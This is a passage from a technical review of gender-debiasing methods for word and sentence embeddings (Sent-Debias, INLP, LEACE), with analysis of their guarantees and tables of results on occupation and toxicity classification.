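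They compared INLP with removing hand-picked directions from fixed word vectors. These directions were the differences within ten word pairs, the same pairs that Liang and colleagues used for Sent-Debias. After all ten directions were removed, a linear classifier could still predict a word's stereotype with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. Sent-Debias usually removes only one direction, so this result gives little reason to expect it to prevent such predictions, although sentence vectors could behave differently.

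After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, no better than guessing. But a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Another nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance on the same vectors. So if one classifier fails to recover gender, that is weak evidence that the information is gone.

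To apply INLP to BERT's 768-number vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers, which could remove up to 300 dimensions. That many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested a single projection, based on the averages of the two groups, on word vectors. It protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP did better on the word-level association test, perhaps because the extra rounds removed more bias or only because they changed the vectors more.

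### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when linear protection holds for a set of vectors with gender labels. No linear predictor of the label can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant answer, under any convex loss (including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers), if and only if the groups have the same average vector.

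Many corrections make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance, among all corrections that consist of a linear map plus a constant. Write $\mu$ for the overall average, $\delta$ for the difference between the two group averages and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. For two groups and an invertible $\Sigma$, their formula simplifies to

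$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Like one-dimensional Sent-Debias, this method subtracts a multiple of a single direction. The direction is the difference between the averages rather than a PCA direction, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ adjusts the amount subtracted to account for correlations with other features.

The guarantee covers only convex losses, and accuracy isn't one, so a rule can still predict gender better than chance. Suppose that three men lie at 1, 1 and −2 on some axis and three women at −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average zero, yet a rule that calls everyone above zero male and everyone below zero female is right four times out of six. Ordinary training wouldn't find this rule, because a constant answer minimises the training loss.

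It also covers only linear predictors. If all the men lie at 0 and the women are split evenly between −1 and 1, the averages are again equal, but a classifier that uses distance from zero identifies everyone correctly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

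Finally, the guarantee covers only the data used to fit LEACE, taken as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens within smaller groups. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men, and that nurses lie at 1 on some axis and surgeons at 0. Women then average 0.8 and men 0.2. A method can make these averages equal by moving both occupations to the same point, but this removes the information used to classify occupation. If it keeps the occupations one unit apart, it must place women lower than men in the same occupation, for example by 0.6 in each. A classifier could then distinguish female nurses from male nurses.

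He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods whenever the task label and the sensitive attribute are associated. The proof applies to any vectors, including those for sentences. They also tested LEACE on image vectors from four vision models, using 85 pairs of face attributes. In all four models, the supposedly erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label.

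### Testing the output of Sent-Debias

Sent-Debias comes with no such guarantee, so only testing its output can show what it leaves behind. The occupation predictor that Kenneweg and colleagues trained on fine-tuned, debiased BERT hardly got worse. *How Far Can It Go?* describes a similar test on the large versions of BERT and ALBERT without fine-tuning. A classifier learned to tell male from female using words such as "he" and "woman" in natural sentences. It then labelled stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences with no gendered words.

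| Model | Accuracy on stereotyped words | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 78% → 76% | 0.20 → 0.02 |
| ALBERT-large | 83% → 82% | 0.33 → 0.02 |

Confidence is the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Sent-Debias left the classifier with very low confidence but nearly the same accuracy. The remaining gender signal is weak, but a later classifier can compensate by giving it more weight. Context-Debias, a method that retrains the model to separate stereotyped words from gendered ones, lowered accuracy to 62% for BERT and 63% for ALBERT.

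The paper treats 50% as the ideal, but its published lists contain 30 different male-stereotyped words and 21 female-stereotyped ones. If each word counted equally, always answering "male" would be right 59% of the time. This makes the absolute figures less impressive but doesn't affect the comparison before and after debiasing.

The tenfold fall in BERT's confidence also suggests that the program removed a real gender direction, even though the formula in the paper uses the group averages.

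In the Sent-Debias paper, the SEAT effect for BERT-large, calculated from the vectors of single words, was 1.675 both before and after debiasing. Removing a gender direction should have changed it at least slightly, so the SEAT test may have used vectors that had not been debiased.

### Measuring unequal treatment

Most application tests use a dataset of online biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues' *Bias in Bios* (2019). A model reads each biography and predicts the person's occupation from a list of 28. For each occupation $y$, the true positive rate is the share of people in that occupation whom the model labels correctly, and the gender gap is

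$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{woman},\, y) - P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{man},\, y)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. Such a gap can make an existing imbalance worse. If 15% of surgeons are women, and the model recognises 55% of the female surgeons and 70% of the male ones, then women make up only 12% of the surgeons it finds. A recruiter who searched with this model would see fewer women than the profession contains.

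Gaps in different occupations can have opposite signs, so researchers usually square them, average the squares and take the square root. This gives the typical size of a gap, whichever gender it favours.

### Do bias scores predict these gaps?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between intrinsic scores and bias in applications, but they used fixed word vectors. Later researchers studied models like BERT. Cao and colleagues (2022) compared many language models, and their results also cast doubt on intrinsic scores as an indicator of bias in applications. Steed and colleagues (2022) studied text classification with RoBERTa and concluded that bias in the pretrained model contributes little to bias in the finished classifier.

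*How Far Can It Go?* objects to part of Steed and colleagues' evidence. They measured the pretrained model's bias by how strongly it predicts "he" or "she" in sentences like "___ is a doctor". Sent-Debias changes the final vectors the model uses to make this prediction, so it can lower the score without removing the stereotype. If so, they may have found no effect on the classifier because their measure of bias was poor, rather than because the pretrained model's bias doesn't affect the classifier's.

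In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) changed the training data for a task, fine-tuned RoBERTa on it many times, and checked whether two intrinsic measures of bias changed with the bias in the model's decisions. One was CEAT, a relative of SEAT that uses words in natural sentences. The other, compression, measures how easily a classifier can extract gender from the model's vectors.

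For occupation prediction, CEAT explained at most 8% of the variation in any measure of unequal treatment, while compression explained up to 35%. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, CEAT explained 25% of the variation in the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and compression explained 82%. CEAT may have done poorly partly because its scores barely differed between the occupation models, which left little variation to predict from. Still, these results suggest that a developer who wants an early warning of unequal treatment should try to extract gender from the vectors instead of measuring associations.

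Orgad and colleagues then froze each fine-tuned encoder and retrained only its classification layer on the original, unbalanced data. The last two columns give the correlation between the gap in each occupation and the percentage of women in that occupation. A correlation of zero would mean the gaps don't follow the existing imbalance.

| Training data | Compression | Correlation, original classifier | Correlation, retrained classifier |
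|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples made the decisions much fairer by this measure, but the encoder still contained nearly as much gender information as before, and most of the bias came back with the new classifier. Balanced data also reduced the bias when Orgad and colleagues did not train the encoder. So a model can contain plenty of gender information and still make fairly even decisions, as long as the classifier doesn't rely on it. But the bias may return if someone reuses the encoder with a different classifier.

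Schröder and colleagues dispute the claim that bias in the vectors hardly matters. They trained occupation classifiers on frozen vectors from 22 models, with and without Hard-Debias, and compared pairs of classifiers whose gender gaps were unusually large or small. Their SAME score correctly identified the more biased classifier 66% of the time. The older association test, on which SEAT is based, was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Within individual models, if an occupation's biographies lay closer to female terms, even with names and pronouns removed, the classifier tended to recognise women in that occupation more often.

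This is good evidence that associations in the vectors can shape decisions, especially when the encoder stays frozen. It gives less support for choosing a model by one overall score. Schröder and colleagues rarely found a statistically significant correlation across whole models, and a score that identifies the worse of two extreme cases only two times out of three is a weak guide. Abdullah X's 2026 test with surnames also found no reliable link between the strength of a model's associations and its decisions.

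### Sent-Debias on occupations and online comments

The most direct way to find out whether Sent-Debias makes decisions fairer is to use it in an application. *How Far Can It Go?* does this for the seven most female and seven most male occupations in *Bias in Bios*, and for Jigsaw, a set of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not. It reports the gap in true positive rates and also a counterfactual measure, which is how much the predicted probability changes on average when someone swaps the gendered words in a text. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

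| Task and model | Gender gap | Effect of swapping words | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, BERT-large | 13.5 → 13.2 | 5.1 → 0.7 | 98.4 → 98.3 | 98.2 → 98.2 |
| Occupations, ALBERT-large | 13.8 → 14.5 | 6.0 → 0.7 | 98.2 → 98.1 | 97.9 → 97.8 |
| Comments, BERT-large | 4.4 → 7.4 | 11.6 → 6.9 | 89.6 → 89.8 | 93.4 → 92.6 |
| Comments, ALBERT-large | 7.7 → 10.2 | 14.3 → 6.4 | 89.4 → 76.5 | 91.6 → 87.0 |

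On occupations, Sent-Debias removed almost 90% of the effect of swapping gendered words, but the gender gap changed by no more than its margin of error of 2 to 3 points. The method learned its direction from sentences that differ only in gendered words, and it made the classifier nearly insensitive to them, so the gap must come mainly from something else in the biographies. Deleting the names and gendered words from the training texts lowered BERT's gap only from 13.5 to 12.5 points, which supports this explanation.

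The gap shows no sign of narrowing on the comments either. BERT's gap rose by three points, though the margin of error on each figure is about two points. The gap in false positives, harmless comments that the model labels toxic, fell slightly, from 11.8 to 10.8. ALBERT lost a lot of accuracy, but the margin of error for women was 18 points, so some training runs probably failed. ALBERT was also unstable on comments with the gendered words deleted, even without Sent-Debias, so the method may not have caused the loss.

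*MABEL* tests Sent-Debias on all 28 occupations with the base version of BERT. Sent-Debias lowered accuracy from 84.14% to 83.56%. Accuracy was 1.19 points higher for men than for women before debiasing and 1.18 points higher afterwards. The typical gap within an occupation was 14.4 points both before and after. *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* (2023) repeats these figures from *MABEL*, so the two papers count as one experiment.

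*MABEL* also has two tests on specially written sentences. In Bias-NLI, the model reads a pair such as "The woman ate a bagel" and "The nurse ate a bagel" and should answer that neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. Sent-Debias raised the share of correct answers from 87.9% to 91.1%, but the average probability the model gave the correct answer fell slightly, from 0.799 to 0.793. The method seems to have corrected some close decisions without making the model more confident overall.

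The other test, WinoBias, checks whether a model can connect "he" or "she" with the right occupation. In the harder sentences, where the pronoun can only be resolved from meaning, BERT scored 86.6 when the answer fitted the stereotype and 54.0 when it didn't. Sent-Debias changed these scores to 85.1 and 54.1. The gap narrowed by 1.6 points, but 1.5 of those came from doing worse on the stereotyped sentences. Someone who cares about equal performance would count this as progress, but it barely helped the people whom the model already misread.

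### Do stronger methods do better?

INLP and LEACE did reduce the occupation gap, in experiments that used BERT's frozen vectors instead of fine-tuning the model:

| Method | Accuracy | Typical gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sent-Debias, fine-tuned BERT | 84.1% → 83.6% | 14.4 → 14.4 |
| INLP, frozen BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 |
| LEACE, frozen BERT | 79.3% → 77.3% | 19.8 → 8.4 |
| LEACE, frozen BERT, classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 19.8 → 15.8 |

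The comparison isn't entirely fair to Sent-Debias. INLP and LEACE used the biographies' gender labels, so they could find directions along which men's and women's biographies differ. Sent-Debias used only its word pairs and unrelated text. Fine-tuning also gives a model more chances to recover removed information, and it started from a smaller gap.

In LEACE's last row, refitting the occupation classifier on the erased vectors reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, although the guarantee against linear prediction of gender still held on the data used to fit LEACE. The guarantee means that a linear classifier's average output is the same for women and men across the whole dataset, but the gap compares women and men within one occupation, where their average vectors can still differ. INLP addresses this problem by training the gender classifier in each round on people from a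 single, randomly chosen occupation, which pushes the method to remove gender differences within occupations as well. INLP halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.
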